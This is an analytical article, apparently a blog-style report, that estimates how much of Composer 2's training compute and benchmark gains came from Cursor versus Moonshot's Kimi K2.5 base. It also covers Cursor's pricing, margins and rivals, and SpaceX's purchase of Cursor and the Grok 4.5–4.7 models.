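operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

The forward pass takes 2 operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many because it calculates how the loss depends on both the inputs and the weights of each layer. Cassano made the same point on Sequoia Capital's podcast when he described training as "effectively three forward passes."

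K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

If that is a quarter of the total, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and Cursor contributed about 8.6 × 10²⁴.

Cursor could have done this much computing in the roughly seven weeks between Moonshot's release of K2.5 and its own release of Composer 2. It had tens of thousands of GPUs. If it used 10,000 of them and each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a fraction of what its NVIDIA B300 chips can reach at low precision, the work would have taken about ten days.

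Cursor probably spent most of its share of the compute on RL. That share, 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, would be enough to pretrain a model of this size on 45 trillion tokens. Cursor has not published how many tokens it used for continued pretraining, but 500 billion would account for only about 1 percent of its compute. Even 15 trillion, as many as Moonshot used to turn Kimi K2 into K2.5, would account for only a third. So if Robinson was right, Fynn's "with RL" probably described where most of Cursor's compute went, but the word "just" was misleading.

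### The first 15 trillion tokens

The 15 trillion tokens in this estimate cover only the second half of Moonshot's pretraining, because Moonshot had already trained Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a later stage on longer sequences added at most 700 billion tokens, less than 5 percent of the second half. Moonshot also used about a trillion tokens to train the part of the model that processes images, but that part is small and training it took little compute.

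The Kimi K2 pretraining should count, because K2.5 started from K2's parameters just as Composer 2 started from K2.5's. Including it doubles the base's compute to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Robinson did not say whether he had included it, and the answer changes the result:

- If he had, the total was about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, of which Cursor contributed 1.7 × 10²⁵. On the same 10,000 GPUs, this would have taken Cursor about 20 days, which is still feasible.
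- If he had not, Cursor contributed 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the base's true share was 40 percent.

Both figures also leave out the compute Moonshot used for fine-tuning and RL, which it has not published. Moonshot released only the finished version of K2.5, so Cursor started from a model that already included that work.

Synopticon's article estimates that the base cost $8.8 million and that Cursor spent another $26 million to $35 million. The article calculated Cursor's spending by applying Sanger's "4×" to the cost of the base, so its estimate is not independent evidence of the compute share.

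### Do rollouts count as training?

In RL, the model has to generate rollouts before it can be trained on them, which takes a forward pass for every token. Whether this counts as training compute is debatable. The updates would be impossible without the rollouts, but generating them does not change the model's parameters, and Kimi's pretraining compute does not include the effort of writing the web text it was trained on.

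The choice can make a large difference. Cassano said generating rollouts with well-optimized software should take about a third as many GPUs as training, or a quarter of the combined total. Dzhulgakov said the conventional setup gives two thirds of the GPUs to rollouts. The table shows how the base's share would change if Robinson had counted all of Cursor's GPU use, including rollouts, but not the Kimi K2 pretraining. For simplicity, it treats all of Cursor's training as RL.

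| What counts as Cursor's compute | Base's share, K2.5 stage only | Base's share, with Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and rollouts | 25% | 40% |
| Training only, if rollouts took a quarter | 31% | 47% |
| Training only, if rollouts took two thirds | 50% | 67% |

The figure in the last row is probably too high for Composer 2, because Cursor used Fireworks' optimized software to generate rollouts. But the same facts could reasonably support a figure of nearly half instead of Robinson's "quarter".

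Cursor later put its share of Composer 2.5's compute at 85 percent, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. Cursor has not published how it calculated either figure.

### How much better did the model get?

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives K2.5's scores in Cursor's harness, along with Moonshot's own results for the two public benchmarks. All scores are percentages.

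| Benchmark | K2.5 in Cursor's harness | K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 2 | Gain in Cursor's harness | Gain over Moonshot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | 25.3 | None |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 14.4 | 10.9 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 8.6 | 0.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2's gain over Kimi K2.5 shrinks to 0.7 points if you use Moonshot's figure for Kimi K2.5. That is about two tasks out of 300, too few to mean much. Cursor seems to have accepted this, since its report calls the two models' performance on this benchmark "similar" despite the 8.6-point gap in its own harness.

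The same K2.5 weights scored 7.9 points higher in Moonshot's harness than in Cursor's. Moonshot gave the model a shell, four simple tools for viewing and editing files, and a tool for submitting the answer. Moonshot also wrote system prompts specifically for work on code repositories. Cursor used its own product's tools and added only a short request to solve the issue.

A model can lose points in an unfamiliar harness even when it can work out how to fix the bug. If it is used to an editing tool that replaces one exact piece of text with another, and the new harness requires a different format, it may make invalid calls, waste turns correcting them, or damage the file. It may also fail to use an unfamiliar search tool that would help. RL in the new harness reduces these mistakes, which raises the model's score without necessarily making it better at finding bugs.

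Other models also scored below their developers' figures on this benchmark in Cursor's harness, GLM-5 by 6.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by only 2.0. Cursor adjusts its harness for the leading models it offers, so the Claude models may have had an advantage over the Chinese ones. K2.5's score could also depend on its settings, since Moonshot got its best SWE-bench results with thinking mode turned off and Cursor did not specify the mode in its results.

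As much as 7.9 of the 8.6 points may have come from adapting K2.5 to Cursor's harness. Testing this would require running Composer 2 in Moonshot's harness, which outsiders cannot do without the weights. The 8.6 points are a real improvement for Cursor customers, who would use either model in Cursor. The 0.7-point difference is a better guide to whether Cursor made K2.5 better at fixing software issues in general.

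The improvement on Terminal-Bench is more convincing. Composer 2 scored 10.9 points higher than even Moonshot's figure for K2.5, a difference of about ten of the 89 tasks. This may still overstate the gain somewhat, because Moonshot tested K2.5 without thinking. Its method for managing context in thinking mode did not work with the Terminus 2 harness.

CursorBench shows the largest gain, but only Cursor can run it, so there are no results from another harness to compare. If K2.5 had the same 7.9-point disadvantage there, Composer 2 would still be about 17 points ahead. This estimate is rough because the disadvantage could be larger on long tasks with vague requests. Cursor also trained Composer 2 specifically to do better at this kind of work, and a gain this large is hard to explain by the harness alone.

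Synopticon also cites a test by the web company Vercel on tasks for Next.js, its framework for building websites. Composer 2 solved 76 percent of the tasks and K2.5 solved 19 percent. The article wrongly credits the whole 57-point difference to Cursor's RL, since the models also ran in different harnesses, Composer 2 in Cursor and K2.5 in OpenCode. When Vercel added a file of documentation, K2.5's score rose to 52 percent without any training, and Composer 2's rose to 95 percent.

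### Comparing the two companies' gains

The article's main argument is that Moonshot contributed more of the model's ability than Cursor did. Between Kimi K2 and K2.5, the SWE-bench Multilingual score rose from 47.3 to 73.0 percent and the Terminal-Bench score from 27.8 to 50.8. Cursor then added 0.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 10.9 on Terminal-Bench.

This comparison is useful evidence against the idea that three quarters of the compute produced three quarters of the ability, but it is much less reliable for dividing the credit. The scores come from different harnesses, and gains usually get harder as a model improves. The comparison also leaves out CursorBench, which is closest to what Cursor was trying to improve. Synopticon's estimate that Moonshot gained 14 to 18 times as many points per dollar has all these problems and also relies on the uncertain cost figures.

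### Compute, scores and dependence

Cursor's share of the compute doesn't measure how much its training achieved. If Cursor had needed twice the compute to get the same result, its share would have risen from 75 to 86 percent. The share also leaves out the work of designing the tasks, rewards and environments, which was probably among Cursor's most important contributions.

Score gains are closer to what customers care about, but they depend on the test and the starting point. If Cursor had reached the same final scores from a weaker base, its gains would have looked larger. Score gains also exclude abilities that K2.5 already had and Composer 2 needs for every task, such as understanding an English request or knowing common programming languages.

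Another way to judge Cursor's share is to ask whether each company needed the other's work. Moonshot finished K2.5 without Cursor, but Cursor needed an existing model to make Composer 2. It had skipped pretraining to save time. Cassano hoped that later versions of Composer would use a base model built by Cursor.

Even so, Cursor could probably have built a good coding model on GLM-5 or DeepSeek V3.2, which it also considered. It would have had to repeat its expensive training, with no guarantee of the same result. Cursor needed a strong open-weight model from another developer, but not necessarily Kimi.

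AI developers constantly build on each other's work, so Composer 2's dependence on K2.5 does not by itself settle whose work it is. Moonshot started K2.5's image-processing component from SigLIP, an existing Google model, and named SigLIP in the technical report. Moonshot relied on SigLIP much less than Cursor relied on K2.5, but nobody would call K2.5 a Google model because of it.

### Whose model is it?

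Cursor's documentation called Composer 2 "Cursor's own agentic model." That is fair if it means that Cursor decided how to train the model and controls who can use it, but some readers wrongly took it to mean that Cursor had trained the model from the beginning. Cursor made the distinction itself in May, when *Introducing Composer 2.5* named K2.5 as the base of both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 and contrasted them with a larger model that Cursor was training "from scratch."

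Calling Composer 2 "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" understates Cursor's work. It leaves out the continued pretraining and treats the RL as a minor addition, although the RL probably took more compute than Moonshot's second pretraining run and produced large gains on CursorBench and Terminal-Bench.

Sawers accurately placed Composer 2 between "a wrapper on an external model" and a model Cursor trained entirely by itself. His claim that most of the work came from Cursor's additional training and tooling is less certain, because it relies on Robinson's compute figure.

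The best public description is Moonshot's, which Willison preserved. Moonshot called K2.5 "the foundation" and credited Cursor with the continued pretraining and RL. The product name could also have credited both companies. "Kimi K2.5+Cursor", in the style one of Cursor's customers had suggested, would have been about right.

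## Why did Cursor build its own model, and how could it charge so little?

Cursor built its own model mainly because it depended on Anthropic and OpenAI, which supplied its best models and also sold competing coding tools. It could charge little for Composer 2 because each token takes relatively little computation. But Cursor has not published its margin on the model, and as recently as January 2026 it was spending more to serve its customers than they paid.

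### List prices in March 2026

The standard version of Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Composer 2 Fast cost three times as much. Composer 1.5 had cost $3.50 and $17.50, according to VentureBeat, so the standard price fell by 86 percent in about six weeks. Some websites mistakenly give these figures as prices per thousand tokens.

The table includes the cost of a task with 1 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens, all charged at the full rate. The GPT-5.4 prices are calculated from Vantage's *Cursor's Composer 2*, which says Composer 2 Fast costs 40 percent less than GPT-5.4 for input and 50 percent less for output.

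| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Example task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $0.63 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $7.50 | $1.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $15.00 | $3.25 |
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $17.50 | $4.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $6.25 |

For Composer 2, the calculation is

1 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $2.50 = $0.625.

Opus 4.6 cost ten times as much as the cheaper version of Composer 2 for both input and output. But Cursor made the fast version the default, and Opus 4.6 cost only 3.3 times as much as that. Customers had to switch versions to get the lower price.

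### How caching and failed attempts change the comparison

A coding agent's input usually costs less than the full per-token rate. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model after each round of tool calls, so most of the input is text the model has already processed. The provider can cache the intermediate results for that text and charge less for it.

Suppose a job takes 20 turns. The first input is 12,000 tokens long, and each later one is 4,000 tokens longer than the last. The inputs total 1 million tokens, but only 88,000 are new, and the other 912,000 are repeats. Cursor charged $0.20 per million cached tokens for Composer 2 and $0.35 for the fast version. Anthropic's standard 90 percent discount for cached tokens brings the price for Opus 4.6 to $0.50 per million.

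| Model | 88,000 new input tokens | 912,000 cached tokens | 50,000 output tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.04 | $0.18 | $0.13 | $0.35 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $0.13 | $0.32 | $0.38 | $0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.44 | $0.46 | $1.25 | $2.15 |

Opus 4.6 now costs about 6 times as much as Composer 2 and 2.6 times as much as Composer 2 Fast. The gap narrows because Cursor discounted repeated text by only 60 percent on the standard version. Anthropic also charges extra to cache text, which would add about 11 cents to the Opus total.

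Real jobs can repeat even more of their input. Willison reported token counts from a large project in which AI agents rewrote Bun, a set of JavaScript tools that Anthropic owns. The agents used 72 billion cached input tokens, 5.9 billion uncached input tokens and 690 million output tokens, so about 92 percent of the input came from the cache. With that mix, Opus 4.6 would cost only 4.3 times as much as Composer 2.

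Differences in token size favor Composer. Cursor noted at launch that Anthropic's tokens were about 15 percent smaller, so the same text takes roughly 18 percent more of them. In the 20-turn example, this would raise the ratio from about 6 to about 7.

Models also differ in how much they write and how often they succeed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* charts the median cost per CursorBench task, which accounts for token use. Composer 2 used about as many tokens as other models, but it cost about as much per task as smaller models or large ones set to think less. Its accuracy was close to that of the large models at full effort.

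The chart supports Cursor's claim that Composer 2 was good value, but Cursor did not publish the underlying figures, and a median does not reflect how expensive the longest jobs are. It is also unclear whether the chart uses Composer 2's list price or Cursor's cost of running the model. Elsewhere in the report, Cursor compares its own cost of running the model with other companies' prices, which include their profits.

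Composer 2.5, the next version, had the same standard price as Composer 2 and came second on cost per task in outside tests by Artificial Analysis, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

If a developer can simply repeat a failed attempt, the average cost of a solved task is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. This hardly affects the comparison on CursorBench, where Composer 2 and Opus 4.6 had similar scores. It matters much more for the hard software issues in Artificial Analysis' index, on which Composer 2 succeeded 12 percent of the time and the newer Opus 4.7 about 47 percent. With the costs per attempt from the 20-turn example, and assuming that Opus 4.7 costs the same as Opus 4.6, a solved task would cost about

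- $2.90 with Composer 2,
- $4.60 with Opus 4.7,
- $6.90 with Composer 2 Fast.

So the default version of Composer 2 could have been more expensive than a Claude model for the hardest work. The comparison is rough because Opus 4.7 got its score at its highest setting, which uses more tokens. Repeating an attempt also may not help if the model keeps making the same mistake, and somebody has to notice the failure. If a developer who earns $100 an hour spends five minutes checking a bad solution, that costs the company $8.33, more than any of these attempts.

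### Why each token was cheap

Composer 2 is cheap to run mainly because so few of its parameters are active. At 2 operations for each of the 32 billion active parameters, a million tokens take

2 × (32 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A GPU that performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second would take 64 seconds to process a million input tokens. At a rental price of $5 an hour, that comes to about 9 cents, well below the $0.50 that Cursor charged. Output costs more because the model can write only a few tokens per run. If the GPU were a tenth as efficient, a million output tokens would cost about 89 cents, compared with Cursor's price of $2.50.

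The rental price and the efficiency are assumptions, and the estimate leaves out attention, idle hardware and Fireworks' profit, but it shows that Cursor could plausibly have charged these prices without losing money. Moonshot charged about $0.60 per million input tokens for K2.5, so Cursor's price was ordinary for a model of this design.

Focusing on code allowed a model of this size to compete with more expensive ones. Cursor wrote in its technical report that Composer 2 was "likely smaller than other proprietary models of comparative ability", though Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their models.

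Moonshot had also paid for the pretraining, but this probably explains less of the low price than it seems to. Synopticon's estimate of the base's cost, $8.8 million, is less than half a percent of Cursor's annualized revenue. Even if the true figure was several times higher, Cursor could have spread the cost over a huge number of tokens. The saving looks larger if it includes Moonshot's salaries, failed experiments and earlier models. Anthropic and OpenAI have to cover such costs themselves, partly through their token prices.

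Cursor has not disclosed Composer 1.5's size or running costs, so the large price cut from that model to Composer 2 can't be attributed to lower costs alone. *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*, a Decoder article based on Forbes reporting, says that Composer 1.5 was much cheaper for Cursor to run than Anthropic's large models were to buy. Yet Composer 1.5's list price was higher than GPT-5.4's. Cursor may therefore have had room to cut the price even without a model that was cheaper to run.

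Many customers paid through subscriptions rather than paying the list price directly. VentureBeat lists individual plans at $20, $60 and $200 a month, and a business plan at $40 per user. Individual plans had a separate usage allowance for Composer, which Cursor called "generous" in its launch post without giving a number. A company that sells subscriptions can lose money on its heaviest users as long as lighter users pay for more than they use.

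### Was Cursor making money?

Cursor's gross margin was negative 23 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin* (2026). This means Cursor spent $1.23 on the direct costs of serving customers for every dollar of revenue. Its annualized revenue was between $1 billion and $2 billion, so the quarter's revenue was probably $250 million to $500 million, which implies a gross loss of roughly $60 million to $115 million.

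By late April, the margin had only recently turned positive. The Next Web's *Cursor is raising $2 billion at a $50 billion valuation* (2026) credited the change to Composer and to cheaper models from other companies.

A simple calculation shows how Composer could have had this effect. Suppose Cursor earns $100 and spends $123, all of it on outside models. It then moves a quarter of the work to a model that costs a sixth as much, the approximate ratio in the 20-turn example:

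0.75 × $123 + 0.25 × $123 / 6 ≈ $97.

The margin rises from negative 23 percent to about 3 percent. Real usage was more complicated, since Cursor already had its own models in January, but moving even a modest share of the work can turn a loss into a small profit.

Composer 2 came out only in March, so it can't explain the whole change. Cursor's mix of customers was also changing. In the Cursor forum thread *The future of Cursor is becoming claude code?*, a customer quoted Forbes' report that enterprise contracts provided 13.6 percent of revenue in November and businesses provided about 60 percent by March. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. But Forbes also reported that Cursor made money on business plans and lost it on consumer subscriptions, so a shift toward businesses would have raised the margin by itself.

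The accounting is also uncertain. The Information reported that some startups, including Cursor, record part of their spending on running models as marketing. This improves gross margin but does not change the total loss.

None of these reports gives a margin for Composer 2 itself. Cursor's finances have become harder to separate since SpaceX bought the company, because SpaceX's AI revenue also includes computing leases and Grok (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

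### Suppliers that were also competitors

Newcomer reported in 2025 that Cursor's biggest losses came from a group of individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily, which left Cursor with large bills from Anthropic. Cursor's suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also sold their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to the same developers.

This gave the suppliers a cost advantage. Suppose Anthropic charges $100 for tokens that cost it $40 to generate. If Cursor pays full price, it has to charge its customers at least $100 to break even, while Anthropic can sell the same usage through Claude Code for $40 without a loss. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Large customers usually negotiate discounts, which would reduce the gap, but a supplier has little reason to sell to a competitor at cost.

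The gap may have been very wide. Forbes reported that Cursor's internal analysis found a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could use up to $2,000 of computing in 2025. Another person, who had seen analyses of Anthropic's spending, put the figure at about $5,000 in early 2026. Both figures are maximums, not averages. The Decoder noted that outsiders don't know what Anthropic pays to run its models, and if the estimates used list prices, the real cost was lower. Still, Cursor could not have matched such an offer while paying anything close to list price for Claude.

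Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025, six months after its general release, according to Anthropic. Cursor passed the same mark that month, more than two years after it launched its first coding assistant. By February, according to Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, Claude Code was at $2.5 billion and Cursor at $2 billion. Anthropic as a whole had reached $14 billion (Axios, *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation*, 2026), so it could afford to subsidize its coding tool for a long time. Two days after Composer 2's release, Garfinkle wrote in *Cursor's crossroads* (2026) that competition from the two companies could bring Cursor's growth to "a crashing halt".

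Asplund writes that the success of Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.5 forced Cursor to declare an emergency and make its own model a priority. That may explain why Cursor released three models in less than five months, but not why it started building them, since Composer 1 came out in October 2025, about a month before Opus 4.5. Cursor had been paying bills from Anthropic since long before then.

Building its own model let Cursor keep the part of the price that had gone to suppliers as profit. Cursor could also train the model for its own editor and set prices independently of Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot could not take back Kimi K2.5, because Cursor had already downloaded the open weights under a permissive license. But Moonshot could change the terms of later models, as it did with Kimi K3.

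Cursor still depended on its rivals after releasing Composer 2, because customers expected to find Claude and GPT models in the editor and GPT-5.4 was stronger than Composer 2. But Cursor now had a cheaper model for much of its customers' ordinary work, and a better negotiating position as a result.

### OpenAI's purchase of Astral

OpenAI (2026) announced on the same day as Composer 2 that it had agreed to buy Astral, a startup that makes tools for programmers who use Python. The companies did not disclose the price, and the deal still needed regulatory approval. Astral has three main tools:

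- **uv** installs the packages that a project needs and keeps each project's packages separate. If one program needs version 1 of a library and another needs version 2, both can run on the same computer.
- **Ruff** finds likely mistakes, such as a variable that the program never uses, and gives the code a consistent layout.
- **ty** checks types. It can warn a programmer who passes text to a function that expects a number.

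Astral wrote these tools in Rust, which is harder to use than Python but produces much faster programs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires open-source Python tooling startup Astral* (2026) reported Astral's claim that the tools are 10 to 100 times as fast as competing products. Speed is especially useful to a coding agent, which may run the same checks dozens of times during one job and use the error messages to correct its code.

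OpenAI said that Astral's team would join Codex, which had more than 2 million weekly users, triple the number at the start of the year. OpenAI wanted Codex to help with all of software development, including planning, testing and maintenance, and promised to keep supporting Astral's open-source tools. Charlie Marsh, Astral's founder, wrote that the team would "keep building in the open".

Some Python developers were unhappy because so many projects had come to rely on uv. It had more than 126 million downloads in the previous month, according to *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty* (Willison, 2026). Willison trusted the Astral team and was optimistic about the tools, but worried that OpenAI might use its ownership of uv against Anthropic. He also warned that companies sometimes buy a product and its team, then keep only the team. He doubted that building Ruff and ty into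 Codex would work much better than telling the agent when to run them.

Astral's licenses allow anyone to copy the code and develop it independently, which programmers call forking. Astral engineer Douglas Creager described the worst case as "fork and move on", in a comment that Willison quoted. In a discussion on Python's forum, developers disagreed about how realistic this was. One of them counted 536 contributors to uv, but only 57 accounts with at least five contributions, or 45 without Astral's employees and automated accounts. The developer thought this was very few for such an important project, especially if they had to work on it in their spare time.

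Another participant argued that if forking were a real option, OpenAI would have forked the tools rather than pay for the company. This doesn't quite follow, because OpenAI was also hiring the people who wrote the tools. The argument does support the point about maintainers, since the code was already free but OpenAI had to buy the expertise.

A fork would be much easier for a company with money. Cursor's editor is a fork of Visual Studio Code, which is made by Microsoft, whose GitHub Copilot competes with Cursor. Anthropic could likewise pay engineers to maintain its own version of uv. So OpenAI has limited power to hurt its large competitors through Astral, but volunteers and small companies have more reason to worry.

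### Anthropic's purchase of Bun

Anthropic had made a similar purchase on 2 December 2025, when it bought the company behind Bun. Bun runs JavaScript programs, installs packages, runs tests and combines a program's files for release. It had more than 7 million monthly downloads, far fewer than uv. Anthropic promised to keep Bun open source under the MIT license.

Anthropic needed Bun more directly than OpenAI needed Astral. The Decoder's *Anthropic brings Bun in-house, the runtime powering Claude Code's $1B ARR* explained that Anthropic shipped Claude Code to users as a Bun program, so a serious fault in Bun could have stopped Claude Code from working. Codex did not depend on uv in this way. OpenAI was buying tools that agents use on customers' projects and a team of Rust specialists who could work on Codex, which is partly written in Rust.

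Both deals also gave a popular free tool more secure funding. *Anthropic Acquires Bun (2025)* quotes a passage in which Jarred Sumner, Bun's founder, wrote that users would be spared the period when a venture-funded startup "tries to figure out monetization". Astral had investors to repay too. Its paid product was pyx, a private package service for companies. Neither Astral nor OpenAI mentioned pyx when they announced their deal.

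Nothing suggests that Cursor and OpenAI coordinated their announcements of 19 March. Acquisitions usually take weeks or months to negotiate, and Cursor had been training Composer 2 for weeks. But both companies were responding to the same competition. OpenAI and Anthropic were buying tools to go with their strong models, and Cursor needed a model for its popular tool. Each company was trying to control more of what a developer uses, so that it could depend less on other companies and offer a product whose parts worked well together.

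## Did Cursor keep building on Kimi?

Cursor built one more model on Kimi K2.5, Composer 2.5, which it released in May 2026. This time it named the base in the launch post. It then put most of its effort into Grok models, which it trains with SpaceX on newly pretrained bases. Composer 2.5 was still on sale in early December, so SpaceX now owns a product that partly runs on a Chinese open-weight model.

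### Composer 2.5

Cursor named the base, as Sanger had promised in March. It started from the same checkpoint, or saved set of parameters, as it had for Composer 2, so the differences between the two models come from Cursor's training.

The biggest change was in the training tasks. During RL, the model began to solve most of its training problems and had little left to learn from them, so Cursor selected and created harder tasks as the run went on. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2, generating them from real codebases. It also trained the model to communicate better and to match its effort to a job's difficulty.

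Cursor described a new setup for continued pretraining too. It used an optimizer called Muon, which is a rule for turning the gradient into changes to the weights. A matrix of proposed changes can be strong in a few directions and close to zero in others. It can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ,

where the diagonal of Σ contains the strength in each direction. Muon approximately replaces M with UVᵀ, which gives every direction a strength of 1. A change with strengths of 10 and 0.1 becomes one with strengths of 1 and 1, so the model also learns from the weak direction. This calculation needs the whole matrix, but each GPU stores only part of it. Cursor's GPUs exchange their parts, process complete matrices, and send the results back, while working on other matrices during the transfers. The optimizer step took 0.2 seconds on the trillion-parameter model.

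Cursor published these scores, all percentages. The public benchmark figures for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 come from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| CursorBench 3.1, default effort | 52.2 | 63.2 | 61.6 | 59.2 |
| CursorBench 3.1, higher effort | None | None | 64.8 | 64.3 |

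Composer 2's CursorBench score is nine points lower than in March because version 3.1 has harder tasks.

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 scored 6.8 points above Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5, compared with 0.7 for Composer 2. Composer 2 had left open whether Cursor's training did more than adapt Kimi K2.5 to a new harness. Composer 2.5 solved about 20 more of the 300 tasks than Kimi K2.5, which is hard to explain by the harness alone, so Cursor's further training probably made the model better at fixing software issues.

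Outside tests gave similar results. In May, Composer 2.5 came third on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, behind higher-effort versions of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 that cost 10 to 60 times as much. Composer 2.5 ranked first on the index's hard software issues, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Composer 2 had solved only 12 percent of them.

Cursor kept the standard price but doubled the price of the fast version, to $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The fast version remained the default. The 20-turn job that cost $0.83 with Composer 2 Fast would cost $1.47 with Composer 2.5 Fast.

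### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

The Composer 2.5 post also announced a much larger model, which Cursor was training from scratch with SpaceXAI. This was SpaceX's AI division, which grew out of Elon Musk's company xAI and now calls itself SpaceXSI. The two companies had become partners a month earlier:

1. On 21 April, SpaceX said it had an option to buy Cursor for $60 billion, about twice its valuation the previous November. If SpaceX did not buy the company, it would pay $10 billion instead, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*.
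2. In June, SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time. It exercised the option shortly afterward, as Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported.
3. On 14 August, the companies completed the purchase.

Tunguz thought Cursor and xAI each had what the other lacked. Millions of developers used Cursor, but it depended on competitors' models, while xAI had its own models but few users. Anthropic was processing more than 100 times as many tokens as xAI.

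SpaceX paid entirely in stock. Each Anysphere share became 9.7142 SpaceX shares, according to Ehsan (2026) in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*. SpaceX recorded a purchase price of $42.5 billion, plus $23.4 billion in stock awards that employees earn by staying. Accounting rules treat those awards as pay for future work, so they are not part of the purchase price.

Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue in the 48 days between the closing and 30 September. That is a rate of about $4.6 billion a year, more than twice the rate Bloomberg reported in February.

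Cursor wanted the deal for its computing power. It wrote in August that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", which would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. SpaceX plans to add 10 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2027, according to *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### What ten times the compute would have cost

Cursor said in May that the new model would use "10x more total compute", presumably compared with Composer 2.5. A chart on Cursor's Composer page lists Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5 as separate parts of Composer 2.5's compute, so Cursor's 85 percent share seems to be of a total that includes Moonshot's earlier pretraining run. Robinson's "quarter" for Composer 2 may have included that run too.

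This makes a rough estimate possible. Moonshot's two pretraining runs took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If that was 15 percent of the total, Composer 2.5 took

5.8 × 10²⁴ / 0.15 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

The table assumes GPUs that perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and rent for $5 an hour.

| Work | Operations | Time on 10,000 GPUs | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 days | $8 million |
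| Cursor's training for Composer 2.5 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 38 days | $46 million |
| A model with ten times Composer 2.5's compute | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 15 months | $540 million |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and generating rollouts, unless Cursor counted rollouts in its 85 percent. They still show why Cursor wanted a partner, since fifteen months is far too long when competitors release new models every few weeks. SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center had the equivalent of a million NVIDIA H100 chips. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the site could do the same work in about 11 days.

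### From the plan to Grok 4.5

The model that Cursor announced in May was almost certainly Grok 4.5, which the two companies released on 8 July. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 is now available!* describes the model's base as "a new pretrained mixture-of-experts model". 鲍's *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型，剑指Opus 4.8及GPT-5.5*, a Chinese article that draws on The Information's reporting, connects the then-upcoming joint release with a model that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, had described to customers. Truell had said Cursor was training it from scratch at the Colossus data center.

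One reason for doubt is that Cursor's page about Composer still described the larger model as in training in early December. The text is identical to the May announcement, so Cursor probably never updated it. Neither company has published Grok 4.5's total compute, so outsiders cannot check whether it reached the promised tenfold increase.

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor contributed trillions of tokens of training data as well as engineers, and the data included records of how developers and agents work on code. Cursor had trained Composer 2.5 as a coding specialist, but it trained Grok 4.5 on a broader mix that included science, research papers and office work. Large groups of agents built many of the RL environments, which Cursor cited as one way it had used its previous model to speed up work on the next. The previous model was presumably Composer 2.5, which would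 mean that a Kimi-based model helped build Grok 4.5. The records of agents at work may also contain text that Composer models wrote, though Cursor did not specify which models' output it kept.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model" and that SpaceXAI's chart showed it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Cursor left out Grok 4.5's CursorBench score because the training data had accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's codebase, the source of many CursorBench tasks. Cursor said it did not know how much this had helped the model and that it had removed the data for future models. The accident weakens Cursor's earlier claim that CursorBench "completely" avoids the problem of memorized answers.

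Two more joint models followed. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, two days before the purchase closed. It scored 69.9 percent on CursorBench 3.2, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 70.5, according to tbreak. Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September with a new and larger base. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) gives these results, in percent, with prices per million input and output tokens:

| Model | CursorBench 4.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Price |
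|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 71.0 | $2 / $6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 40.4 | 20.3 | 65.2 | $2 / $6 |
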